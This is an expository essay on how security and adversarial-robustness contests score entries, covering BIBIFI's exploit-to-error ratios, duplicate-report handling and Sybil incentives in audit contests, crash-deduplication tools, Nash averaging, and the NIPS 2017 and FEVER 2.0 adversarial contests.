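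A single prize for the sum of both scores would discourage the first trade, because X would be lowering its only score. It wouldn't prevent the trade, since a team with no chance of winning could still give its points away. The 2016 brackets may have helped a little by accident, because they gave mid-ranked teams some reason to protect their build scores.

If a contest gives prizes for several places, two builders can share code and win two of them. The scoring does little to prevent this, so the organisers rely on judges, automated tools and reports from breakers to find copied code, and they disqualify the teams involved. Copying also carries some risk, because a breaker who finds a flaw in one program can try the same break on the other. If the break works on both, both builders lose points.

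Parker and colleagues admit that they can't detect two teams that test each other's programs in private before the deadline. They regard this as a minor problem because it leads to more secure code, which is the purpose of the contest. It matters more for the research, because two teams of two that work together this way are really one team of four, and the researchers would record them as two small teams. Parker and colleagues found that programs from larger teams tended to have fewer security flaws, though the result fell just short of statistical significance.

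The speed formula also allows a trick beyond the three they discuss. A slow builder could ask a friend to enter an extremely slow program, like the 104-second one above, which would raise the slow builder's points on that test from almost nothing to almost 50. A strict time limit on each performance test would keep the effect small.

### What a security flaw should cost

The organisers had to decide how many correctness errors are as bad as one exploit and how much extra speed can make up for either. Their choice of ratio can change the winner. Suppose one program has 80 more ship points than another and the same correctness errors, but breakers prove an exploit against it. If an exploit loses the builder 50 points, twice as many as a correctness error, the faster program wins by 30. If it loses the builder 100 points, four times as many as a correctness error, the slower and safer program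 wins by 20.

Parker and colleagues chose a ratio of 4 to 1. They write that it is hard to say which ratio would be best for security outside the contest, and that one could argue for a higher or lower one. They are fairly comfortable with their choice because outcomes improved when they raised the ratio from the pilot's 2 to 1. But they say the pilot had fewer interesting performance tests. The task and the participants also changed, so the improvement is weak evidence for the ratio.

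It isn't clear when the ratio changed. Later papers cite the 2015 paper by Ruef and colleagues for the 2-to-1 contest, but its formulas already give 2M for an exploit and M/2 for a correctness error, which is 4 to 1. The paper may describe rules that the organisers adopted after the pilot. Nobody has run the same task with the same kind of teams under both ratios.

In a regression analysis of the three main contests, Parker and colleagues found that teams using C or C++ had ship scores about 113 points higher than teams using statically typed, memory-safe languages. Most of this gap came from speed. It shrank only slightly when they recalculated the scores as if every team had implemented all the optional features.

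The average advantage of 113 points that went with C and C++ is worth slightly more than one exploit, or two memory-safety crashes at 50 points each. A program with one distinct crash therefore lost less than half of that advantage. In Secure Log, breakers proved security flaws in five of the nine C and C++ programs, and in three of those five the only security problem was a crash. The 113 points are an average across contests, so a particular team might not have done worse in another language. But a builder who cared only about winning could sensibly have accepted some risk of a crash in return for speed.

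Breakers respond to the ratio too. If it takes an hour to prove a correctness error and three hours to prove an exploit, a breaker earns 25 points an hour from correctness errors. Exploits bring about 33 points an hour at 4 to 1, which makes the harder search worthwhile, but only about 17 at 2 to 1.

Even so, most of the break points in Secure Log came from correctness errors, partly because of the caps. A team could earn 250 points by proving ten correctness errors against one program, but at most 200 from privacy and integrity flaws. Security breaks earned a much larger share of the points in Multiuser DB, which had no separate limit on them, although part of that share came from the misclassified availability breaks.

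There are reasons not to raise the ratio much above four to one. At ten to one, a breaker would have even more to gain by presenting an ordinary error as a security flaw, and one lucky exploit could outweigh weeks of careful work. Ruef and colleagues also hold that any correctness error may be a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet, which would justify awarding it a good number of points. However, one forged deposit in a real bank is probably worse than any number of badly printed receipts, which suggests that four to one is too low for a task like ATM.

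Organisers could at least recalculate the final ranking under several ratios and publish the results. If the same program wins at 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, the organisers' choice of ratio, which they more or less had to guess, didn't matter much. Recalculating would not show how builders and breakers would have behaved under another ratio.

Audit contests let anyone examine a client's blockchain code and claim a share of a fixed pot for the flaws they find. Platforms differ in how much more they reward high-risk flaws than medium-risk ones. Code4rena's rules, *Awarding*, give 10 shares for a high-risk flaw and 3 for a medium-risk one, while CodeHawks' rules, *What is a finding?*, give 5 and 1.

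HackenProof, a third platform, divides the pot by severity in advance, with 40% for critical flaws, 30% for high-risk ones and 15% for medium ones. The ratio between the payouts for a critical flaw and a medium one therefore depends on what people find. If they find one critical flaw and ten medium ones, each by a single person, the critical flaw brings 40% of the pot and each medium one 1.5%. If they find eight critical flaws and one medium one, each critical flaw brings 5% and the medium one 15%. The client knows how much it will spend on each kind of flaw, but people deciding what to look for don't know how much a flaw will pay.

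### Other ways to pay breakers

Duplicates are a bigger problem in audit contests than in BIBIFI, because money is at stake and many people enter anonymously. Many audit contests use a formula that reduces each finder's pay faster than an equal split would as duplicates increase. If n people report the same high-risk flaw, each receives 10 × dⁿ⁻¹/n points, where d is below 1. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* lists 10 points for a sole finder, 4.5 each for two finders and 2.7 each for three, which corresponds to d = 0.9. Code4rena now uses 0.85, and it used 0.9 for low-risk reports before February 2022.

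The formula is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person reports the same flaw through several accounts. A sole finder who submits twice receives 2 × 4.5 = 9 points instead of 10. But Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, points out that submitting twice loses points only if nobody else has found the flaw. If one other person has, one entry earns 4.5 points and two entries earn 2 × 2.7 = 5.4.

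The table compares the rules for a flaw worth 100 points to a sole finder. The last column gives the change in a cheat's total from submitting the flaw twice when one other person has also found it. The figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Rule | Two finders, each | Three finders, each | Change from a second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, as in BIBIFI | 50 | 33.3 | +33% |
| d = 0.9 | 45 | 27 | +20% |
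| d = 0.85 | 42.5 | 24.1 | +13% |
| d = 0.5 | 25 | 8.3 | −33% |

If m other people have found the flaw, a second account multiplies the cheat's points by 2d(m + 1)/(m + 2). When m = 0, the multiplier is d, so the cheat loses points. As m grows, it approaches 2d, so if d is above 0.5, a second account gains the cheat points once enough other people have found the flaw. But with d = 0.5, two honest people who find the same flaw independently get 25 points each, a quarter of what either would have earned alone. Organisers who choose a higher d accept some cheating in order to treat honest finders better.

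A cheat has to guess how many others will report the flaw. Drastic Watermelon calls this the biggest obstacle, and notes that some platforms remove it by judging reports while the contest is still running. A participant who learns that three people have reported a flaw, themselves included, can add two more copies from other accounts and raise their own total from 2.7 points to about 3.9, which leaves the others with less. Under BIBIFI's plain split, a cheat doesn't have to guess, because a second entry doesn't lower their total even when nobody else has found the flaw. However, a BIBIFI team has no pot to claim and has to place well under one name.

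The declining formula also encourages people to form teams, which is one of Code4rena's stated aims. Two people who find a flaw separately get 4.25 points each, or 8.5 together, but they get 10 in total if they report it as a team. BIBIFI's organisers, by contrast, had reason to worry when separate teams cooperated.

A rare flaw can pay far more than a common one. In Code4rena's sample calculation, the only person to find one high-risk flaw receives about $4,800 (paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar). Nineteen people reported another high-risk flaw, and a full-credit report of it earns about $17. An equal split would have given the sole finder only 19 times as much as each of the others. Part of the gap comes from a 30% bonus that Code4rena adds to the report it selects for publication.

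Organisers can also deduct points for failed attempts. Topcoder awards 50 points for a successful challenge and deducts 25 for a failed one, so a contestant gains on average only if the chance of success is above one third. The servers accepted 38% of breaks in Secure Log, so the average breaker would have gained only a little under a similar penalty. Breakers would probably have checked the specification more carefully. They might also have given up on unusual attacks that they weren't sure the automatic check would accept, and these may be the attacks the organisers most wanted to see.

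CodeHawks disqualifies anyone when more than 85% of their reports are invalid, instead of penalizing each mistake. A person with one valid report and six invalid ones gets nothing, while a person with two valid and six invalid ones is paid in full. CodeHawks says this leaves room for some mistakes but stops people from flooding the system. Flooding does more harm in audit contests, where people have to read the reports, than in BIBIFI, where a failed break only uses some computer time.

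Organisers can also set the points for each flaw in advance. *The Fine Print*, the rules of a find-and-patch contest from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives every challenge a fixed number of points based on its difficulty. This requires the organisers to know the flaws beforehand. BIBIFI's organisers don't, so they use the number of teams that find a flaw as a rough measure of its difficulty. If ten teams find the same flaw, each gets a tenth of its points.

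Organisers could also give all the points to the first finder. In the Multiuser DB example, if A had submitted everything first, A would have 125 points, B none and C 25. Second accounts and trades between breakers would earn no extra points, because repeated reports would score zero. But the contest would become a race, and a team that spent two days understanding a program could lose to one that ran a quick test on every target in the first hour. Breakers would also stop submitting flaws they believed others had already reported, so the organisers couldn't tell whether one team or twenty could find them.

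Code4rena comes close to this rule in one case. For urgent flaws that it calls "live criticals", only reports that meet certain criteria are eligible for payment. Code4rena gives prompt reporting as one of its reasons. That makes sense for a flaw that could cost someone money before the contest ends, but nobody is using the programs in BIBIFI, so a break submitted on the last day is as useful as one submitted on the first.

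## How duplicate reports are reduced to distinct flaws

Suppose a gallery program stores times in a field that can't hold numbers above 65,535, so 70,000 wraps around to 4,464. One team records an event at 70,000 and then one at 5,000, which the program accepts although it should reject any event earlier than the last. Another team has a guest arrive at 60,000 and leave at 70,000, asks how long the guest stayed, and gets a nonsensical answer. A third team does the same with a different guest. All three breaks are valid, but the same flaw causes them all.

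The oracle can't merge these three breaks, because it compares outputs, and their commands and wrong answers differ. But if a programmer widens the field, all three stop working. The BIBIFI organisers rely on this and leave the merging to the builders.

### One repair, one flaw

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) explain how a repair can show that different crashing inputs trigger the same bug. If two inputs crash a program before a repair and neither does afterwards, both trigger the same bug, provided that the repair is minimal. Klees and colleagues admit that what counts as a single bug is subjective and has no easy answer.

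In BIBIFI, the equivalent condition is that a fix must be atomic. A judge decides whether it is, partly from information the builder supplies. In the example, the judge should accept a fix that only widens the field, but reject one that also corrects the order in which the program lists guests.

Parker and colleagues report that judges took one or two minutes to check most fixes. The builders in Secure Log submitted 375 fixes covering 2,252 breaks, about six breaks per fix. At one or two minutes each, checking all the fixes would take about six to thirteen hours. The judges rejected 30 fixes, or 8%. Checking fixes was still the organisers' most time-consuming task during the contest. One person ran the contest full time, and two others helped to judge.

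The low rejection rate doesn't prove that the builders merged their breaks correctly. Parker and colleagues saw some teams submit several narrow fixes where the judges would have allowed one general fix, because the teams feared rejection. Each unnecessary split adds a flaw to the count, and the judges had no reason to reject the narrow fixes, since each was atomic.

### Builders who fixed nothing

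The method works only if builders submit fixes, and many didn't. The table uses figures from Parker and colleagues, who rounded down the shares in the fourth row. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Secure Log | ATM | Multiuser DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted breaks | 9,482 | 2,482 | 2,046 |
| Fixes submitted | 375 | 166 | 320 |
| Breaks covered by fixes | 2,252 | 966 | 926 |
| Share of accepted breaks covered | 23% | 38% | 45% |
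| Share covered, counting only builders who fixed something | 56.9% | 72.5% | 64.6% |
| Breaks per fix | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Even a diligent builder might leave some breaks uncovered, because repairing a flaw that only one break showed earns no points. But in Secure Log, 7,230 of the 9,482 breaks remained uncovered, and nobody knows how many flaws they represent. If duplicates were as common among them as among the covered breaks, all 9,482 would reduce to about 1,600 flaws. If every uncovered break showed a different flaw, the total would be about 7,600. The true number is probably between these estimates, since builders had the most to gain from repairing the flaws with the most duplicates.

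Duplicate reports can greatly lower a builder's score if the builder doesn't submit fixes. Suppose two programs each have ten correctness errors, and breakers have submitted six breaks for each error. At 25 points per error, a builder who submits ten atomic fixes, one for each error, finishes with a resilience score of −250. A builder who submits none finishes with −1,500, though both programs have the same number of errors. The 1,250-point difference is about eleven times the average ship-score advantage of C and C++ teams over teams that used safer statically typed languages.

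Parker and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missing fixes. Teams far behind the leaders may have decided they couldn't win. Students who took the contest as the final part of an online course only needed a minimum score to pass, so they may have stopped once they had it.

The differences between the contests fit the explanation about students. All the Secure Log contestants came from the online course, compared with 84% in ATM and 65% in Multiuser DB, and the share of covered breaks rose as the share of online students fell. But the task also changed each time, and three contests are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the students.

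The 2016 contest addressed the other explanation by adding bracket prizes for teams outside the top three. Parker and colleagues ran a regression and found that the prize structure didn't explain who submitted fixes. The prizes may have been too small. Each bracket had one winner, so a place in the bracket for fourth and fifth was worth $250 on average, and a place in the next one down was worth $187.50. Moving up from the lower bracket to the higher one therefore gained a team about $62, shared among two or three people. Most contestants were online students, who couldn't win these prizes.

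The same regression showed that teams with higher scores at the end of the break phase fixed a larger share of their breaks. Builders whose programs had fared badly were therefore the least likely to remove their duplicates, which biased the final scores by exaggerating the difference between good and bad programs.

Parker and colleagues conclude that the resilience score is not a good measure of code quality. They instead use whether breakers proved at least one security flaw in a program, which doesn't depend on merging duplicate reports. They also analyse the breakers' scores from before the fix phase, because they couldn't tell with confidence which teams had found the same flaw. Their results on breaking success therefore describe how much each team submitted, including duplicates.

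### Charging builders until they repair

Wi, Choi and Cha's *Git-based CTF* describes a contest for university courses that handles both problems differently. They object that BIBIFI's organisers have to check every fix by hand, which is a burden for a teacher. In their contest, every team both attacks and defends. A team with a flaw loses points at regular intervals until it repairs the flaw, and the team that exploited it keeps gaining points until then.

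The contest has two kinds of flaw, and duplicate reports are merged differently for each. Each team writes a program, then makes altered copies of it, each with one planted flaw. An attack has to retrieve a secret text from the running program. The teacher's script runs the attack against the original and every altered copy. If the attack works only on one altered copy, it used the flaw planted there. Merging is automatic for planted flaws because the original program already serves as the fixed version.

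If the attack works on the original, the team has found a flaw that the builder left by accident. The script can't distinguish between accidental flaws, so it counts all of those in a program as one until the builder publishes a repair. Other teams can read the repair, which no judge checks, and if it is incomplete they can attack again and restart the deductions.

This makes repairs urgent for every team, even those with no hope of winning. But the deductions measure how long a program had at least one known flaw, which depends on the team's speed as well as the number of flaws it left. A program with five open flaws loses points at the same rate as a program with one. A builder who repairs all five in a single large change also stops losing points sooner than one who repairs them one by one, so builders have no reason to keep their fixes atomic, and counting flaws would still require a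 judge.

Parker and colleagues hoped that such deductions would help in BIBIFI, but there is little evidence for this. Wi and colleagues ran their contest once, in a graduate course at KAIST, a South Korean university, in spring 2018. Twenty-one students in six teams wrote a messaging program in C or C++. They reported 14 accidental security flaws and 18 other errors, and fixed 12 "bugs", in about ten hours each on average. If all 12 were security flaws, the students fixed 86% of the security flaws. If the 12 included other errors, they fixed 38% of all the errors reported, which is no better than in the ATM contest. The students were also doing coursework under a teacher who could see everything they submitted.

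### Merging crashes automatically

Parker and colleagues asked builders to merge breaks because they considered automatic merging still a research problem. Most of that research comes from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps those that make it crash. A fuzzer can collect thousands of crashes from a few bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes three kinds of merging tools, which compare crashes by the call stack, the code that ran, or the meaning of the program.

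The call stack is the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. A stack-hashing tool turns the most recent few, usually three to five, into a short code and treats crashes with the same code as duplicates.

The number of functions included can make the count of distinct flaws too high or too low. In an example from Klees and colleagues, a function called `format` damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, call `format`.

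- With the last three functions, the tool sees `output`, `prepare` and `format` every time and correctly counts one bug.
- With five, it also sees `f` or `g` and counts two.
- With two, it sees only `output` and `prepare`. If another faulty function also passes damaged text to `prepare`, the tool merges two different bugs.

The fuzzer AFL instead compares the jumps a program made between pieces of code. It counts a crash as new if the program made a jump that it had made in no earlier crash, or skipped one that it had made in every earlier crash. A program that checks whether its input starts with the letter "a" and then crashes either way would give two "unique" crashes.

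Klees and colleagues measured both methods on cxxfilt, a small programming tool with years of published repairs. They built 812 successive versions and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every one to see which repair stopped each crash. They also inspected the repairs by hand and split one batch of changes into five. This applies the approach of the BIBIFI fix phase to a program's history, and Ruef and Hicks worked on both projects.

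The inputs reduced to nine bugs, plus a few crashes that nobody had fixed. Stack hashing with three functions would have given a count of 595 bugs, and AFL's method 57,044. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that their own count could be slightly off, but errors of that size wouldn't make either method accurate.

Besides overcounting bugs, stack codes can wrongly merge distinct ones. About 16% of the codes matched more than one bug. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug, and both of their codes also matched other bugs, so a tool could have discarded that bug as a duplicate. In a contest, overcounting would take points from builders, while wrongful merging would take points from breakers who find something unusual, which the split rule is supposed to reward.

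The same difficulties appear in firmware, the software built into devices. *FirmReBugger* (2026) explains that an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, can add a function to the call stack at an unpredictable moment. The same bug can then produce different stacks on different runs. The heuristics also sometimes merge different bugs, so testers miss one.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn each crash's stack and error report into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Crashes with similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a program groups those whose numbers are close. The paper compares this method with three existing tools on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. It reports two percentages. Purity is high when each group contains crashes from only one bug, and inverse purity is high when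 all the crashes from one bug are in the same group. The F-measure combines the two.

| Tool | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of stacks and error reports | 98 | 94 | 94 |
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 98 | 69 | 76 |
| DeFault | Pieces of code associated with crashing | 82 | 97 | 82 |
| Igor | Simplified maps of the code that ran | 78 | 83 | 72 |

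The averages are encouraging, though Herter and colleagues had to write their own version of DeFault because its code isn't public. Some failures that would matter in a contest also don't show up in the averages. The target xmllint had eight bugs, but Crashwalk sorted its crashes into 825 groups, GPTrace into 22, Igor into four and DeFault into one. DeFault's single group still got a better F-measure than GPTrace's 22, at 75 against 68, because one bug caused 79% of the crashes. With DeFault's grouping, a builder would lose points for one flaw instead of eight. On another target, tiffcp, GPTrace produced the right number of groups, six, but put crashes from different bugs in the same group.

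When several groupings are of similar quality, GPTrace picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden by a coarse grouping will probably reappear in the next round of testing, after programmers have fixed the others. That is sensible for a company that tests continually, but a BIBIFI contest has only one break phase, so a breaker whose flaw was merged into somebody else's group would have no later chance to get it counted separately.

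These tools couldn't handle most BIBIFI breaks. A program that prints the wrong room number finishes normally, so there is no crash or call stack to compare. In Secure Log, breakers proved crashes in five of the nine C and C++ programs. AFL's method could still record which code ran, but it overcounts crashes by a factor of thousands, so it is unlikely to do well on wrong answers. Parker and colleagues see more promise in tools that analyse what the program does. One of these, semantic crash bucketing, treats crashes as duplicates if the same change to the program stops them, so it also relies on fixes.

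### Making one team find and repair

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had no separate builders. In its final in August 2025, seven teams entered autonomous systems that had to find and repair flaws in existing open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in *SoK*. A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw and up to six for a patch, whereas BIBIFI builders can only win back lost points.

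Duplicate proofs barely lowered a team's score, since the rules only reduced the points for late submissions. But according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the winning system, teams lost points for submitting several patches for the same root cause, so whoever wrote the patches had to merge the duplicates.

Four of the seven systems chose patches by calculating the smallest set that stopped every proof they had. For example, a system might have five proofs and three patches. The first patch stops proofs 1, 2 and 3, the second stops 3, 4 and 5, and the third stops only 2. The system should submit the first two, because the third would add nothing and might incur a penalty. A system that waits for more proofs can choose a better set, but its points decrease over time. Shellphish held patches back for at least an hour, while three other teams submitted theirs as soon as they had calculated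 a set.

The systems also used stack traces and similar signals to avoid sending duplicate proofs, and two used language models to group them. But after its central scheduler crashed, the system from the team Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers still had to validate the patches by hand after the contest, because a patch can block one input and pass the software's tests without repairing the underlying mistake. Using such a patch to count flaws would also give a wrong total, since other breaks with the same cause would still work.

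BIBIFI's organisers could now ask an AI system to write the fixes that builders never submitted, then run every break against each repaired program. At six breaks per fix, the 7,230 Secure Log breaks not covered by a fix would need about 1,200 fixes, which would take 20 to 40 hours to judge at the old speed. Judging would probably take longer, because the judges would have to reject more fixes. Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had more than 75% of their patches accepted, but two had only 32% and 23%.

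## Contests that run every attack against every defence

In BIBIFI, nobody knows how a program would have fared against a break aimed at a different program. A table with a row for each defence and a column for each attack shows this. The organisers still have to turn each row into a score, and the rule they choose can decide who wins. Duplicates are a problem again, because a copied attack adds a column.

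### How the scoring rule picks the winner

In this invented table, each cell gives the percentage of test images that a defence still labels correctly after an attack has altered them.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 95 | 50 | 80 | **75** | 80 | 50 |
| Defence B | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | **85** | 20 |
| Defence C | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | **60** |

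A has the best average, B the best median and C the best worst case. The average makes sense if the defence will meet an attacker drawn at random from the contestants. The worst case makes sense if attackers will find out which attack works best and use it. The median describes a typical attack and isn't affected by how badly a defence does against its worst one, so B would still have the best median if attack 3 fooled it on every image.

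If another team enters a copy of attack 2, the averages become 68.75 for A, 70 for B and 63.75 for C. B now wins, although no defence has changed. If the team copies attack 3 instead, B's median drops from 85 to 52.5 and A wins on the median with 80.

Copies of an attack don't change a defence's worst-case score, which is the lowest score in its row. But a new attack can only lower that score or leave it unchanged, so a defence that scores 60% at worst against three attacks may be weaker than one that scores 50% at worst against 150.

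The organisers score each attack by averaging its column. Attack 1 fools the three defences on 5%, 10% and 35% of images, an average of 16.7%. Attack 2 averages 35%, and attack 3 wins with 43.3%. If someone enters a copy of defence A, attack 2 rises to 38.75%, attack 3 falls to 37.5%, and attack 2 wins. A team could therefore help a friend's attack by entering an extra defence that the attack beats easily.

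### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) propose a way to keep copies from distorting rankings. In one example, three AI agents take three tests and average 86, 85 and 84. Adding a fourth test that is a slight variant of the third changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. People who put together a set of tests usually have to spot such redundancy themselves. Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted a calculation that would do it for them.

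Nash averaging treats the table as a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of defences to make the score high, and the other chooses a mixture of attacks to make it low. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The attacker's equilibrium mixture supplies the weights for averaging each defence's row.

In the table above, the attacker never uses attack 1, because attack 2 does more damage to every defence. The equilibrium puts a weight of 2/3 on attack 2 and 1/3 on attack 3. If the attacker used attack 2 more often, the defender would switch to B, and if the attacker used attack 3 more often, the defender would switch to C. The weighted scores are:

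- A: 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 80 = 60
- B: 2/3 × 85 + 1/3 × 20 = 63.3
- C: 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 70 = 63.3

A, which won on the plain average, comes last. Much of its lead came from attack 1, which no sensible attacker would choose.

If a team enters a copy of attack 2, the attacker can divide the 2/3 weight between the two copies in any way, so the game has many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads the weights most evenly, which here gives 1/3 to each copy. The three scores stay the same. Copying a defence doesn't change the other entries' scores either.

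They prove this for exact copies, but rival teams are more likely to submit attacks that are only similar. For small changes in the table, they prove only that a mixture nobody can beat in one table is nearly unbeatable in a slightly different one. The weights can still change sharply. In one of their examples, an agent's score falls abruptly from 0 to about −1.5 as a small adjustment to the table passes a threshold.

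Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on published results for 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari video games. Several programs beat the human on the plain average, but the human ties for first place with the best programs under Nash averaging. They conclude that the collection has too many games that suit current programs and too few that test specifically human skills.

Ties at the top are normal with this method, because all entries with a positive weight in the equilibrium get the same score. B and C tie in the example, so a contest with one first prize would need another rule to separate them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two more objections. The ranking may depend on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and the organisers can't give more weight to the tasks that matter most. In the example, attack 1 gets no weight,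 which would be a mistake if it were the cheapest attack and the one criminals actually used.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the method takes control away from the user and is only as good as the entries. Its weights come from the attacks and defences that teams submitted, so it can't make up for an attack that nobody thought of. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier extension of the method to games with more than two players doesn't guarantee protection against copies.

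### Image classifiers in 2017 and 2018

The organisers of the NIPS 2017 contest ranked entries by their plain average score. A defence earned a point for each altered image it labelled correctly, and an attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on one image. Kurakin and colleagues describe rules meant to keep the pairings comparable. Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. The organisers set a limit of between 4 and 16 steps, on a scale of 255, on how far an attack could change each pixel, and trimmed any change that went further. Attackers couldn't send test images to the competing defences.

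The organisers didn't use an attack to score defences if it crashed or ran out of time on some images. They also didn't use defences that crashed to score attacks, so attackers gained nothing by making a defence fail to run. Judging by the published totals, 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted.

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's worst case, meaning its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most.

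| Rank by average | Team | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly, but one attack fooled it on 88% of images. The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case accuracy and would have won if entries had been ranked that way. Its average accuracy was only eight points lower than the winner's.

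With 145 attacks, a defence that fails completely against one of them loses only about 0.7 points from its average. Many of the attacks were also weak. The defence scores included 65 targeted attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong label. The best of these succeeded only 40% of the time, and every one failed completely against at least one defence. A high average therefore partly reflects how many weak attacks the contest attracted.

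TSAIL narrowly won the attack prize. Its attack fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 77.7% for the runner-up, Sangxia. Against the single defence that resisted each attack best, TSAIL's succeeded on only 13.6% of images and Sangxia's on 34.1%. An attacker who doesn't know which defence they will meet might well prefer Sangxia's.

Kurakin and colleagues take the gap between average and worst-case scores as a sign that an attacker could still fool these classifiers by finding the right images. They also note that defences like TSAIL's, which clean up an image before classifying it, have failed against attackers who know about them. Nobody in the contest could design an adaptive attack on TSAIL's defence, and the adaptive attacks that came later bear on how far such scores measure robustness.

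A follow-up contest, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, let attackers query the defences. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in one track, more than 60 teams took part. The organisers continually tested attacks against only the current top five defences, and defences against only the current top five attacks. Weak entries could therefore no longer inflate anyone's score, but the top five may be near-copies of each other. *Guessing Smart* reports that most winning defences were variations on one training method and most winning attacks were of one general type. No image-cleaning defence was among the leaders, though one had won the year before.

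### Judging examples made of language

Attacks on images are easy to judge because a tiny change to a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows. Changing one word in a sentence, however, can change its meaning, and no oracle can determine the new correct answer. Two contests modelled on BIBIFI, both for text-processing programs, handled this problem in different ways.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the main task of Build It Break It, The Language Edition, a contest held in 2017. Builders wrote programs that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers saw how these programs had labelled some sample sentences. They then took other sentences that the organisers supplied and changed each one slightly to make a pair, such as "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but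 a crude program might take "mad" as a complaint. A pair broke a program if the program labelled one sentence correctly and the other incorrectly.

A breaker's score against each program was the share of the breaker's pairs that broke it, multiplied by the program's accuracy on ordinary sentences. The organisers then averaged these scores over all the programs. A breaker whose pairs broke a program with 80% accuracy 25% of the time scored 20 points against it. This gave breakers more credit for breaking an accurate program than an inaccurate one. The team from Utrecht University won with 31.17, ahead of Ohio State University with 28.66. Two teams that used software to generate their changes scored 19.28 and 7.48.

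The organisers scored the builders in two ways, and a different program won on each. Strawman, a program meant as a naive baseline, had the best average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 0.528. A neural network from the University of Melbourne had the smallest share of breaks, 24.39%, and an F1 of 0.518.

Counting breaks also favours programs that are consistently wrong. In one of Utrecht's pairs, the breakers changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a sentence praising a director, and labelled both versions positive. Two simple programs got the first right and the second wrong, which counted as a break. A more elaborate neural network labelled both sentences negative, which did not count as a break because it got both wrong.

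The breakers labelled their own pairs, and the organisers used those labels for scoring. The organisers also collected labels from paid online workers so that teams could check for large disagreements. Ettinger and colleagues later reviewed the breakers' labels and found some questionable. They recommended that future contests add a validation phase, perhaps only for pairs that builders or other breakers dispute.

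A reviewer called a film bizarre, sometimes repulsive and "a little too willing" to swoon in its own embrace. Breakers from Ohio State changed the quoted phrase to "just willing enough" and labelled the edited sentence positive. All six programs classified it as negative. Ettinger and colleagues treat this as a limit of the programs, but some human readers would probably also read it as negative. A breaker who supplies both the sentence and its official label can earn points from a doubtful label as well as from a real flaw.

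Few outside teams took part as builders. The main task had four breaking teams and six programs, but the organisers supplied three of the programs. A second task, on answering questions about a sentence, attracted one breaking team and no outside builders. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that some people don't want to submit work for others to break, and suggest letting them enter anonymously.

FEVER 2.0, held in 2019, tested programs that check factual claims against Wikipedia. A program had to decide whether a claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the available evidence, and to identify the right evidence if it was supported or refuted. Its FEVER score was the share of claims on which it did all this correctly. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* that breakers could submit up to 1,000 new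 claims, divided equally among the three answers. Twice a day, they could test samples of 50 claims against all eight programs.

Here the organisers checked every submitted claim themselves, counting it as valid if it was grammatical, had the right label and followed the guidelines. They used the share of valid claims to calculate both scores, as their earlier paper, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, had proposed.

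- The potency of an attack is c × (1 − f), where c is the share of its claims that are valid and f is the average FEVER score of the programs on them.
- The resilience of a program is its average FEVER score across the attacks, with each attack weighted by its c.

Suppose a breaker's claims reduce the programs' average score to 20%, but only half of the claims are valid. The breaker's potency is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A breaker who submits nonsense will lower every program's score but have a potency close to zero.

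| Breaker | Valid claims | Potency | Potency divided by share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 66.8% | 78.8% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 51.5% | 79.6% |
| Organisers' rule-based baseline | 82.3% | 49.7% | 60.3% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that without the correction for validity NbAuzDrLqg would have narrowly won instead of TMLab. Another breaker, Papelo, had the highest share of valid claims, 91%, and a potency of 64.8%. The organisers disqualified it because all its claims had the same answer, that the evidence was insufficient.

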